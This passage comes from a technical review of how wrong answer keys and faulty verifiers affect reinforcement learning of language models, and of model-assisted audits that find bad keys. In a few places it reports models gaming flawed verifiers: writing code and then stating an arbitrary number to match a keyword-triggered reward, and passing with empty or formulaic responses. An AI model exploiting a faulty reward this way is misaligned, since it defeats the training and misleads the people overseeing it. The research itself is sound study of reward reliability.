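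They tested this by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping rewards at random. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive, barely changed when $J$ was 0, and fell almost to zero when $J$ was −0.1.

Training can still progress at different speeds when $J$ is the same. With $J$ at 0.3, the model did somewhat better when all the errors were rejections of right answers than when they were all acceptances of wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards may explain this. For a question the model solves 13% of the time, accepting wrong answers makes the rewards vary more than rejecting right ones does, so the expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is less than half as large.

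Rad and colleagues summarize the first regime as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise delays the final result but doesn't change it. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noisy rewards leave the model at a permanently lower success rate. The results differ because the second includes a penalty that holds the model close to its starting point, so the weaker signal from noisy rewards moves it less far. *Rate or Fate?* reaches the same conclusion when it includes such a penalty, and the drop in success rate shrinks as the penalty gets weaker. In practice a trainer also stops after a fixed number of steps, so even a pure delay can lower the final accuracy.

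### Why an average J misleads

If grading errors are random, a right answer marked wrong in one rollout will probably be marked right in another, and more rollouts bring the average reward closer to the truth. But a wrong key causes the right answer to be rejected every time, so sampling more rollouts only makes the wrong signal more precise.

The rates therefore have to be worked out for each question, as El Mansouri and colleagues do in their theory. For a question $q$ with a wrong key, the false-negative rate $\rho^-(q)$ is 1, so

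$$J(q)=1-\rho^+(q)-1=-\rho^+(q)$$

Here $\rho^+(q)$ is the share of the model's wrong answers that match the key. If the key is inactive, this share and $J(q)$ are both zero. If the key is active, $J(q)$ is negative. For example, suppose the correct answer is 12 and the key is 14, and the model answers 12 in 80% of rollouts, 14 in 5% and other numbers in 15%. A quarter of its wrong answers match the key, and $J(q)$ is −0.25. The convergence result in *Noise-corrected GRPO* requires $J(q)$ to be positive, so it doesn't cover questions with a wrong key.

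An average over the dataset hides this. Imagine 1,000 questions, 900 of them with correct keys and a perfect verifier, 60 with inactive wrong keys, and 40 with active wrong keys like the one above. The average $J$ is 0.89. If we consider only each question's own rewards, the model learns at full speed on the 900, learns nothing on the 60 and gets worse on the 40. Longer training makes it even worse on those 40. Random errors with the same average $J$ would instead slow learning slightly on every question.

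One study found that training still worked when 40% of the rewards were flipped at random. Zhu and Kang criticize earlier claims of robustness like this one because a rule-based verifier with a wrong key doesn't flip rewards at random.

### How correct keys on other questions can help

Models trained on wrong keys can still improve on the questions whose keys are wrong, at least for a while. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 800 mathematics questions, half of them with wrong keys. For each question they recorded the majority answer, the most common one among the rollouts. Early in training, the share of correct majority answers rose at a similar pace in both halves. Later, the half with wrong keys fell behind. The researchers call the early phase Early Correctness Coherence, and their method for correcting keys, Online Label Refinement, relies on it.

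They attribute the effect to shared parameters. An update that makes the model handle fractions more carefully on one question also helps it on others, including those whose own keys penalize the right answer. Their theorem states when this help is strong enough. It tracks the ratio of the true answer's probability to that of the key's answer, on a question with an active wrong key. On average, the logarithm of this ratio changes in proportion to

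$$\Delta=\gamma(1-e)G_c-eG_n$$

Here $e$ is the share of questions with wrong keys, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on questions with correct and wrong keys. The coupling $\gamma$ measures how much an update towards the right answer on a correctly keyed question also favours the right answer on a wrongly keyed one. The first term is the help from correct keys, and the second is the damage from wrong ones. The help wins if

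$$e<e_c=\frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c+G_n}$$

If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal, training can withstand wrong keys on up to a third of the questions when the coupling is 0.5, but on only 9% when it is 0.1. Above the threshold, the theorem predicts that the wrong answers come to dominate.

The threshold can also fall during training, which may be why the questions with wrong keys lag later on. The average size of the advantages is 1 in a group where half the rollouts earn a reward, 0.48 where 15 of 16 do, and 0 where all do. As the model masters the correctly keyed questions, $G_c$ shrinks, and those questions give less help to the ones with wrong keys. With a coupling of 0.5 and $G_n$ fixed at 1, a fall in $G_c$ from 1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 33% to 9%.

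The theorem makes several assumptions that may not hold in training. It requires the model to start out favouring the true answer over the key's, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the model already prefers. The coupling is an average, so a question unlike any other in the dataset may get no help. The guarantee also includes an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, and at 8 or 16 rollouts this term could be as large as the effect. The theorem is more useful for explaining the early improvement than for calculating a safe error rate.

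### Scattered and patterned errors

The coupling between questions can also spread mistakes. Whether it does depends on what the wrong keys have in common.

Scattered errors follow no pattern. One key contains a typing mistake, another is missing a minus sign, and a third gives the answer to a different question. An update towards the wrong answer 14 on one question does not push the model towards any particular wrong answer on the next, so the effects on its general reasoning mostly cancel out, though each active key still makes the model more likely to get its own question wrong.

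Patterned errors follow a rule that the model can learn. A textbook may use an unusual convention without stating it, or an annotator may habitually round intermediate results. An author might also write many questions like the CritPt one that didn't specify whether to use Pauli matrices or spin operators, and always assume spin operators. A model could then raise its reward on all of them by using spin operators everywhere, even where a question calls for Pauli matrices.

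A model can learn a systematic error from the answer keys even when their overall error rate is low. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, all because of one annotator's habit, and the habit would change the answer to only 60 of the questions. The error rate is 5% across the dataset but 83% on the 60 questions that could teach the model the correct rule. The correct keys on the other 940 questions do little to help, because the habit and the correct rule give the same answers there.

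Controlled experiments support the distinction, although their errors were in the verifier and the keys were correct. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below its normal level. When it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy collapsed almost to zero, and the models learned to write out code and then state an arbitrary number as its result.

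Egashira and colleagues explain such differences by how common a pattern is before training and whether responses containing it tend to be better or worse than average by the true standard. Rewarding a common pattern leads to collapse if it is associated with worse responses, and usually to a plateau if it is associated with better ones. A rare pattern associated with worse responses tends to die out. By this reasoning, an unstated but legitimate convention would spread easily but do limited damage, because it often appears in sound solutions. Keys that reward a careless shortcut would be more dangerous.

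Another of their tests resembles training on keys that all err in one direction. The verifier first accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value on either side, and accuracy stalled. The researchers then halved that range by accepting errors only above the true value or only below it. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, yet the results were worse, especially for one of the two models. Accepting errors on both sides had not pushed the model toward high or low answers, but accepting them on one side apparently trained it to overestimate or underestimate.

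Patterned errors can also consist only of rejecting correct answers. In one run, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, and one of the models learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. It could do this because some correct answers were still rewarded. If every key in a subject is wrong and inactive, none of the model's answers are rewarded, and it can improve in that subject only through what it learns elsewhere.

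## What experiments show about training on wrong keys

Researchers have deliberately trained models on wrong keys, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In 2025, one group reported that a model improved almost as much when trained on wrong answers as on right ones, and another reported that training still worked when rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions. In 2026, a third group showed that many of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and it measured larger drops in performance. The experiments used different kinds of error, which explains much, but not all, of the conflict.

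### Gains from a model's own mistakes

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. To make wrong keys, they had the model answer every training question many times and found its most common answer to each. They kept only the questions where that answer was wrong, and used it as the key. They then trained the model with GRPO, which rewarded it for giving these wrong answers.

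Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. Training on wrong keys raised this by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 for correct keys. Giving rewards by coin toss raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding any response with a boxed final answer, right or wrong, raised it by 13.8.

Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong keys might help. Many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the rollouts that reach them may contain mostly sound reasoning. A model also can't match any key unless it finishes its solution and states an answer the verifier can read, so a wrong key partly rewards doing both.

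They also found that almost any reward seemed to strengthen the model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, and it solved 61% of problems when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. After training on faulty rewards, it wrote code about 90% of the time or more, and problems where it switched from words to code accounted for 58% of the average improvement. Making it start with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. But code doesn't explain all of the improvement, because when the researchers withheld the reward from every response that mentioned Python, training on wrong keys still gave the full gain on MATH-500, though a smaller one on harder contests.

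Llama 3, from Meta, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, had no such useful habit. The Llama models wrote no code. One version of OLMo 2 wrote code 98% of the time, but solved only 21% of problems that way, compared with 40% when it reasoned in words. Training on wrong keys improved these models little and sometimes made them worse. When the researchers stopped rewarding responses that contained Python, the same wrong keys improved that OLMo model by 5.5 points. The effect of wrong keys therefore depended heavily on which of a model's existing habits the rewards happened to strengthen.

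### Clipping, contamination and low baselines

The gain from random rewards is the hardest to explain, because right and wrong rollouts have the same chance of a reward and their advantages average zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The limit holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so the model does more of what it already tended to do. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

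*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. The dispute matters less for wrong keys, because a wrong key gives rollouts different advantages even without clipping.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen's training data probably contained the test problems. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a contest newer than the models, are consistent with this explanation. Correct keys had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards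 Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the model involved in a switch from reasoning to memorized answers. But it counts questions as leaked if the model gets them right only after training, so it partly assumes the contamination it sets out to explain.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, overstate their gains by measuring the untrained model badly. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, puts the model's true starting score at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From that baseline, the gain would be about 14 points with correct keys and 9 with wrong ones. The difference would still be 5 points, but wrong keys would produce 65% of the gain from correct keys instead of 83%, and rewarding boxed answers would produce no gain.

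### Flipped rewards

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that every right answer to those questions earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, the rewards carried no information and the model stopped learning. Llama 3.1-8B was less tolerant of flipped rewards and, according to Gupta and Joshi, collapsed at 30%.

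Lv and colleagues conclude that solutions with wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they rewarded the model for using phrases from a list of 40, such as "we know that", without checking its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model reconsidered its work so often that it ran out of space before answering.

The experiment probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned from flipped rewards. Lv and colleagues report a starting score of 5%, but Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model on the same test. Such a large difference must come mostly from the instructions and how each group extracted answers. Much of the rise from 5% to 72% therefore probably came from the model learning to present its answers properly, which is easier to learn from unreliable rewards than mathematics is.

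Random flips are also less harmful than wrong keys, for two reasons. A flipped question rewards all wrong answers equally, whereas a wrong key rewards only one of them. A wrong key also repeats the same error on every pass through the dataset, while the wrong rewards from the flips had little chance to build up. The 150 training steps that Lv and colleagues report cover only about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems, so the model rarely if ever saw a question twice.

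### Wrong keys that turned out to be right

Zhu and Kang went back to the wrong keys from *Spurious Rewards* in March 2026. They read 20 at random and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, of which the original dataset listed only one. In other cases the checker had failed to recognize a right answer in a different form. They then cleaned the whole set in four steps:

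1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its original answer and listed all the valid answers.
2. A symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong key with that list.
3. GPT-5 examined the keys that the checker still considered wrong, looking for right answers in an unusual form.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of its judgements, added the mistakes they found to its instructions, and repeated the process with a fresh sample. In the last sample they found no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3%.

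The researchers removed the 16.4% of keys they judged correct, which left 12,769 problems. Mistakes by GPT-5 Pro could do little harm, because wrongly adding an answer to the list of valid ones could only make the researchers discard a problem unnecessarily.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. With only wrong keys, its accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, two American school contests. It scored no higher than a model rewarded just for boxing its answer, and up to 5.6 points lower. In the original experiment, the model trained on wrong keys had scored 10 points higher than the one rewarded for boxing. The new result suggests that the model learned little from fully wrong keys beyond how to present an answer.

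Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Averaged over the tests, scores fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. If the drop grows evenly between those two levels, correcting 16% of the keys would recover about 1.5 points, but the gap between correct and wrong keys on MATH-500 widened by 4 points from one study to the other. Differences in software or measurement may explain the rest.

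Zhu and Kang found no safe level of error. The 1.5-point loss with 10% wrong keys is weak evidence on its own, since AIME has only 30 questions a year and one question can shift the score by several points. The steady decline as the share of wrong keys rises is more convincing. Wrong keys also shortened the average AIME solution, from 1,343 tokens with correct keys to 932 with wrong ones.

The damage was more visible when the model had several tries at each problem. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. The model trained on wrong keys did slightly better than the untrained model on a single try, but up to 6.1 points worse over several tries. Training had made it more consistent but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

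Using random integers from 1 to 1,000 as keys did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is surprising because almost all such keys should be inactive. Perhaps answers that were small whole numbers occasionally matched a key, and GRPO's strong response to lone matches taught the model to guess.

Changing the training algorithm did not make up for wrong keys. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the keys wrong, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and PGFC, a correction that adjusts rewards for a known error rate. They gave PGFC the true rate. No variant improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests. All of them stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys, and none raised pass@k.

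### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang ran their most realistic test on BIRD, in which a model turns a question in plain English into a database query. The key is a query written by a person. The verifier runs both queries and gives a reward of 1 if the results match.

The researchers drew 600 training questions at random. One researcher proposed a correction wherever something was wrong, a second checked it independently, and they repeated this until the correction passed. A third settled the two cases they could not agree on. They corrected 372 of the 600 questions, or 62%.

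They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original 600 questions and on the corrected 600. Each run went through the data ten times. They tested the models on 498 other BIRD questions, 161 of which the company Arcwise had corrected. Two of the researchers had checked those corrections. Training on the original questions lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points, depending on the model. PGFC didn't help consistently, and models trained with it on the original questions scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on the corrected ones.

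This is strong evidence that ordinary human errors can do serious damage. The questions were the same apart from the corrections, the loss appeared in all five models, and the corrected test gave no credit for repeating annotators' mistakes. But the result comes from a set where most questions were faulty, so it is weak evidence about a set where 5% are. It also doesn't show whether the wrong keys harmed the models or just had no effect. If most had no effect, the models trained on the original set may have done worse because they had fewer questions to learn from. A comparison with a model trained on only the 228 sound questions would show how much of the loss came from harmful keys.

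### Correct keys with a strict checker

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a common grader error, rejecting right answers. They collected a small reasoning model's responses to Big-Math, a set of over 250,000 problems. A widely used rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 responses. Two language models compared the rejected responses with the keys and agreed that 38.5% were right. A manual check of 200 of these verdicts found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the model's answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

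These rejections made some questions useless for training. Early on, the checker found no right rollout for 50% of the questions, when only 35% actually had none. The model could have learned from its right answers to the misjudged 15%.

The remedy, TinyV, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that re-examines only the answers the checker rejects. It increased the compute needed for training by 6%. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from one test, which the researchers had built from questions whose answers are hard to check. Its average gain on the other three was only 0.2 points. The checker was also known to reject right answers to the training questions, so TinyV would probably help less with an ordinary dataset.

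A model can sometimes reword its answers to satisfy a strict checker, but rewording can't help when the key is wrong.

### Why the results differ

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these results by the type of error. In their view, the harm depends less on how often rewards are wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat whatever earns a wrong reward. The worst collapses in their survey involve faulty verifiers that a model learns to trick with empty or formulaic responses. The experiments above differ in what a model had to do to benefit from an error:

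| Error | What earns a wrong reward | Loss compared with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips on 40% of questions | Any wrong answer to a flipped question | About 4 points on MATH-500 |
| Model's own mistakes as keys, 10% to 100% of questions | One wrong answer that the model already favours | 1.5 to 9.8 points on average |
| Human errors in 62% of database questions | A query result that matches the annotator's | 5.7 to 12.1 points |
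| Right answers rejected for their form | Nothing, but right answers lose rewards | 2.6 to 2.8 points on average |

Random flips are the least harmful kind of error at a given frequency. Right answers still earn a higher average reward than wrong ones as long as fewer than half the questions are flipped, and the flips don't keep pushing the model towards the same mistake. Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings of robustness invalid, but that is too strong for the flipping experiment, which had no contaminated keys and measured something else.

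The survey's categories don't fit every result. Gupta and Joshi class the model's own mistakes among errors it cannot exploit, but in Zhu and Kang's experiment the model earned far more reward from keys made from those mistakes than from correct keys. It could exploit the wrong keys one question at a time, but no single trick worked on all of them, which may be why its accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing.

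*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) supports the view that scattered errors largely cancel out. Flipping up to 30% of the keys at random left the direction of the update unchanged. The paper predicts worse results when many questions share an error, such as a common misconception, or when the model trains on the same questions often enough for the errors to accumulate. Training on BIRD involved ten passes over the same questions, and the annotators may also have made shared errors if they misread the databases in similar ways.

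Random errors can still lower scores. Gupta and Joshi cite drops of 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, who used random flips without clipping. In a coding study by Plesner, flipping all the rewards for up to 15% of questions lowered scores by less than 2 points, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, with flips of individual rewards having almost no effect.

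Even studies of the same kind of error conflict on one point. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer, across seven combinations of models and subjects. In most of these combinations, replacing up to 30% of the keys left test results close to those from training on correct keys. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced, while a Llama model learned the wrong keys almost as fast as the right ones.

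Part of this disagreement is about wording. A loss of 2 or 3 points can count as "close" in one paper and as a measurable penalty in another, and a model that improves with 70% wrong keys may still end well below one trained on correct keys. The method could also repeat the fault in *Spurious Rewards*, since any right answer the checker fails to recognize will count as wrong. Both results suggest that a few percent of scattered wrong keys will seldom ruin a training run in mathematics, though neither shows that such keys are harmless.

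### Overconfidence and lost knowledge

Wrong keys seem to make models more certain. Zhu and Kang measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible continuations and low when it puts most of it on one. Entropy during training was 9% lower on average with wrong keys than with correct ones, which they read as a sign of early overconfidence.

RLVR also causes overconfidence without deliberately wrong keys. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), ordinary GRPO training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME 2024 from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model became overconfident even in its wrong answers. A trainer therefore can't treat high confidence as a sign of wrong keys. Overconfidence also makes the model's confidence less useful for deciding whether the model or the key is right.

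Faulty rewards can damage abilities outside the subject of training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Cai in which Llama-3.2-3B was trained on noisy rewards. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. The errors came from the verifier and the model was small, so the size of the drop may differ for wrong keys or larger models.

Such losses may not show up in an average score. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models were trained on their own majority answers, some of which were wrong. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% from unsolved to solved, even though single-try accuracy stayed level or rose.

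### Models that know better than the key

The mathematics experiments with wrong keys leave out cases where the model is right and the key is wrong. Shao and colleagues selected questions whose majority answer was wrong, and Zhu and Kang removed the keys that turned out to be right. On nearly every remaining question, the model already gave the key's wrong answer more often than the correct one. These experiments therefore show what happens when training reinforces errors a model already makes. The effect on a model that usually answers correctly could be smaller, because its answers rarely match a wrong key, or larger, because it has more correct reasoning to lose when they do.

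BIRD comes closest to testing how wrong keys affect knowledge a model already has, because people wrote the keys and some of the models were large. These models presumably wrote the right query for some questions the annotators got wrong. The overall loss doesn't isolate the effect on those questions, because it also includes questions that both the models and the annotators got wrong. The MedCalc-Bench experiment has a similar limit, since Ye and colleagues did not separate out the questions the model could already answer.

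The wider literature contains little evidence about the strongest models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train any model with more than 32 billion parameters. Most concern mathematics, where a model can often check its own result. A strong model trained against mistaken expert answers in medicine or law might be unable to check its answers this way, and could lose correct knowledge without its reward falling.

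## Finding wrong keys with the help of models

A random sample shows roughly how many keys are wrong, but not which ones. Having experts solve every question would find most of the wrong keys, but few trainers can afford that for tens of thousands of questions. Recent audits therefore use models to flag suspicious keys and have people check those. This finds many errors cheaply, but many of the flagged keys turn out to be right, and the models miss errors when they make the same mistake as the key's author.

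The approach goes back to confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021 for datasets with a fixed set of labels, such as photographs labelled "dog" or "wolf". They train a classifier on part of the data and use it to predict the labels of the rest, so that it never checks a label it was trained on. The threshold for each label is the average probability the classifier gives that label on the examples that carry it. A photograph labelled "dog" is flagged as a possible error if the probability of "wolf" reaches the wolf threshold and exceeds the probability of "dog". Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten standard test sets. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, cites this figure as a reason for its own audit.

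Answer keys for RLVR rarely come from a fixed set of labels, and a classifier trained on data with many wrong keys may learn their mistakes. Newer audits therefore compare the keys with answers from existing models that already perform well in the subject.

### An audit in five steps

The methods below suggest a procedure for a trainer with a large set of questions:

1. Have several models solve every question without seeing the key.
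2. Flag the questions where they agree on a different answer.
3. Have a model with search or code tools make the case for both answers, and settle the questions where a source or a calculation decides the matter.
4. Send the remaining flagged questions to experts who do not know which answer is the key.
5. Give the experts a random sample of questions where the models and the key agree.

The models need to work without the key because seeing it influences them even when it is false. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models graded students' physics answers with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a deliberately false one. Every model graded less accurately with the false solution than with none, and some correct answers received almost no marks because they differed from it. Telling a model to ignore the key is a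 weaker safeguard than withholding it. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, gives its auditing model the key along with an instruction to solve each item "without reference to the proposed gold", meaning the key.

Arguments for both answers help because they show where the disagreement lies. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), GPT-5.4 judged an item after reading up to three models' arguments for the key and up to three for the leading alternative. One item gives the determinant of a matrix as −1 and asks for the determinant of seven times that matrix. One side argued for −49, which is right for a 2×2 matrix, and the other for $-7^n$, which is right for an $n\times n$ matrix. Together, the arguments show that the judge should check whether the question specifies the matrix's size. Land and Bikel reviewed the top flagged items by hand and found that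 GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted the case for the key when both answers were defensible.

Experts can also lose their independence when they know the key. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict a character's decisions, had three experts answer 176 questions with the key hidden. All three chose the keyed option on 157. The other 19 went to a fourth expert, who compared the keyed option with the alternatives and upheld the key every time. The key may have been right in all 19 cases, since two of the three experts had chosen it each time. But a fourth expert who did not know the key, like the physicians who recalculated the MedCalc-Bench scores, would have given stronger evidence.

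### What the flags yield

In an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, most flags were false alarms. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on 48,662 questions. They flagged 1,140 questions where at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer that differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these flags against vulnerability databases, internet standards and similar sources.

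The key was wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and correct in 653 (65.4%). In 16 more, both the key and the majority answer were wrong, and 91 remained uncertain. Two people re-examined 50 of the verdicts and confirmed 46. One wrong key gives 60 bytes as the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The standard counts only the header and the data, so the correct length is 52 bytes.

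The yield was probably low because of the choice of models. Three of the ten had only 8 billion parameters, and their votes counted as much as GPT-5.4's. The figure also depends mostly on one benchmark, AthenaBench, which supplied 795 of the 1,140 flags.

Within one dataset, a miss by every model can be a much better sign of a faulty key than disagreement among the leading models. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical questions to twelve models and then had a model audit some of the keys. Each objection had to survive a second review, whose instructions were to defend the key. When all twelve models had missed a question, 65 of 107 keys turned out to be faulty. When the leading models disagreed, 60 of 445 did. Only six of those 60 keys were wrong or outdated, and the other 54 questions were ambiguous or had another defensible answer.

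### Telling a wrong key from a hard question

A question that most models fail may have a wrong key or may just be hard. Land and Bikel separate the two by looking at which models fail. They use item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker together with the properties of each question. Their data are the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. For question $i$, the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key is

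$$P_i(\theta)=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta-b_i)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_i$ sets where the curve changes, and $a_i$ sets how sharply. The floor $c_i$ is the probability for the weakest models, and the ceiling $d_i$ is the probability for an arbitrarily strong one.

Suppose weak models guess on a four-option question and so match the key 25% of the time. If the question is hard but its key is right, middling models may still match it 25% of the time while the best reach 60%, and the curve of match rate against ability rises towards 1. If the key is wrong, middling models may match it 15% of the time and the best only 2%, because more capable models more reliably pick another option. The curve then falls towards 0.

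Land and Bikel fit every question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compare the two fits:

$$D_i=L_i^{(0)}-L_i^{(1)}$$

The terms $L_i^{(0)}$ and $L_i^{(1)}$ measure how well the curves with ceilings of 0 and 1, respectively, fit the models' answers. A positive difference flags the question.

This flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions they could fit. Of these, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 with the highest scores, 95% were mislabeled, not counting subjective questions. However, GPT-5.4 made these judgments, and the flags also depend on strong models' answers, so a mistake that strong models share could count as a successful detection.

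A much simpler method did nearly as well. Ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, compared with 73.5% when all the models counted equally. The simple count is also the sensible choice for a trainer with only a few models, because with seven models instead of 114, the statistical method's precision in its top 100 fell from 98% to 71%, slightly below the simple count's 75%.

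Land and Bikel's method can still mistake a hard question for a wrongly keyed one. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose keys they treat as correct. On these six, the weaker models guessed almost at random, while the stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. The method also cannot use questions that every model answers identically. Land and Bikel removed these beforehand and inspected by hand the 27 on which every generative model had rejected the key.

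The table compares the yields. "Any fault" includes ambiguous and subjective questions, and a dash means the audit did not report the figure separately.

| Group of questions | Checked | Key wrong or outdated | Any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: at least half the models share another answer | 998 | 24–25% | – |
| Medicine: all twelve models miss the key | 107 | 18% | 61% |
| Medicine: leading models disagree | 445 | 1% | 13% |
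| Medicine: all twelve models match the key | 60 | 0% | 0% |
| Seven benchmarks: flagged by the ceiling test | 874 | – | 81% |
| Seven benchmarks: not flagged by the ceiling test | 18,290 | – | 3% |

Yields also depend on how many keys are wrong to begin with. Let $e$ be the share of wrong keys, $t$ the chance that the models agree on another answer when the key is wrong, and $s$ the chance that they do so when it is right. Then

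$$\text{share of flags with a wrong key}=\frac{et}{et+(1-e)s}$$

If 5% of the keys are wrong, $t$ is 80% and $s$ is 2%, the share is 68%. It drops to 30% if $s$ rises to 10%, and to 29% if $s$ stays at 2% but only 1% of the keys are wrong. A low share can therefore mean that the models are poor judges or that the dataset has few wrong keys.

### What the flags miss

Suppose an audit of 10,000 questions flags 1,000, and that 24% of the flagged keys are wrong, as in the cybersecurity audit, along with 3% of the 9,000 unflagged keys. Experts who check every flagged key will find 240 wrong keys and miss the 270 that weren't flagged. If they remove or repair the ones they found, the share of wrong keys falls from 5.1% to about 2.7%.

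The flags are still useful, because experts find one wrong key for about every four flags they check, compared with one for every 33 unflagged questions. But the audit finds fewer than half of the errors. Even Land and Bikel's more precise flags miss many faulty questions, since their percentages imply about 710 among the flagged questions and about 550 among the rest.

Estimating how many wrong keys were missed requires checking a sample of the unflagged questions. If experts check 300 of the 9,000 and find nine wrong keys, the rate is probably between 1.6% and 5.6%, so between about 140 and 500 wrong keys remain. A sample of 60 is too small. Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit found no faults in 60 questions that all twelve models had answered as keyed, but if 5% of such keys were faulty, a sample of that size would still contain no faulty keys about one time in 20. Their auditor was also a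 model, so it might have made the same mistakes as the others.

The filter in *Jais 3* was designed to keep good questions, even if that meant missing more faulty ones. The Jais team took 15 sets of Arabic questions, with 69,168 items in total, and collected every item that at least one strong model had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then separately reviewed each collected item, including its options and key. The team removed an item only if all three judges found a fault serious enough to prevent reliable answering or scoring.

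The filter removed 3,634 items, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a set on Arab culture to 18.2% in a medical one. For about half of the removed items, at least two judges marked the key itself as wrong. One question, translated from English, is about how many letters a child writes when she copies out the alphabet five times. Its key is 130, which is correct for the 26-letter English alphabet, but the Arabic alphabet has 28 letters, so the answer should be 140.

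According to the report, the filter cannot detect a faulty item if every selected model's answer matched the key. It probably misses other faults too, because an item stays in the set if even one of the three judges overlooks its fault, and the judges see the key, which they may accept too readily. Arabic speakers reviewed a random sample of the removed items, which can reveal unnecessary removals but not missed faults.

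Trainers who care more about finding every error can instead review every item that at least one auditor flags. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested this on 24 known faults in a set of bioinformatics tasks. One fault was a reference program that adjusted for patients' sex although the instructions never mentioned it. The best single model identified 13 of the 24 faults exactly, and five models together identified 20. This approach also gives the experts more false alarms to check.

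### Why models agree on wrong answers

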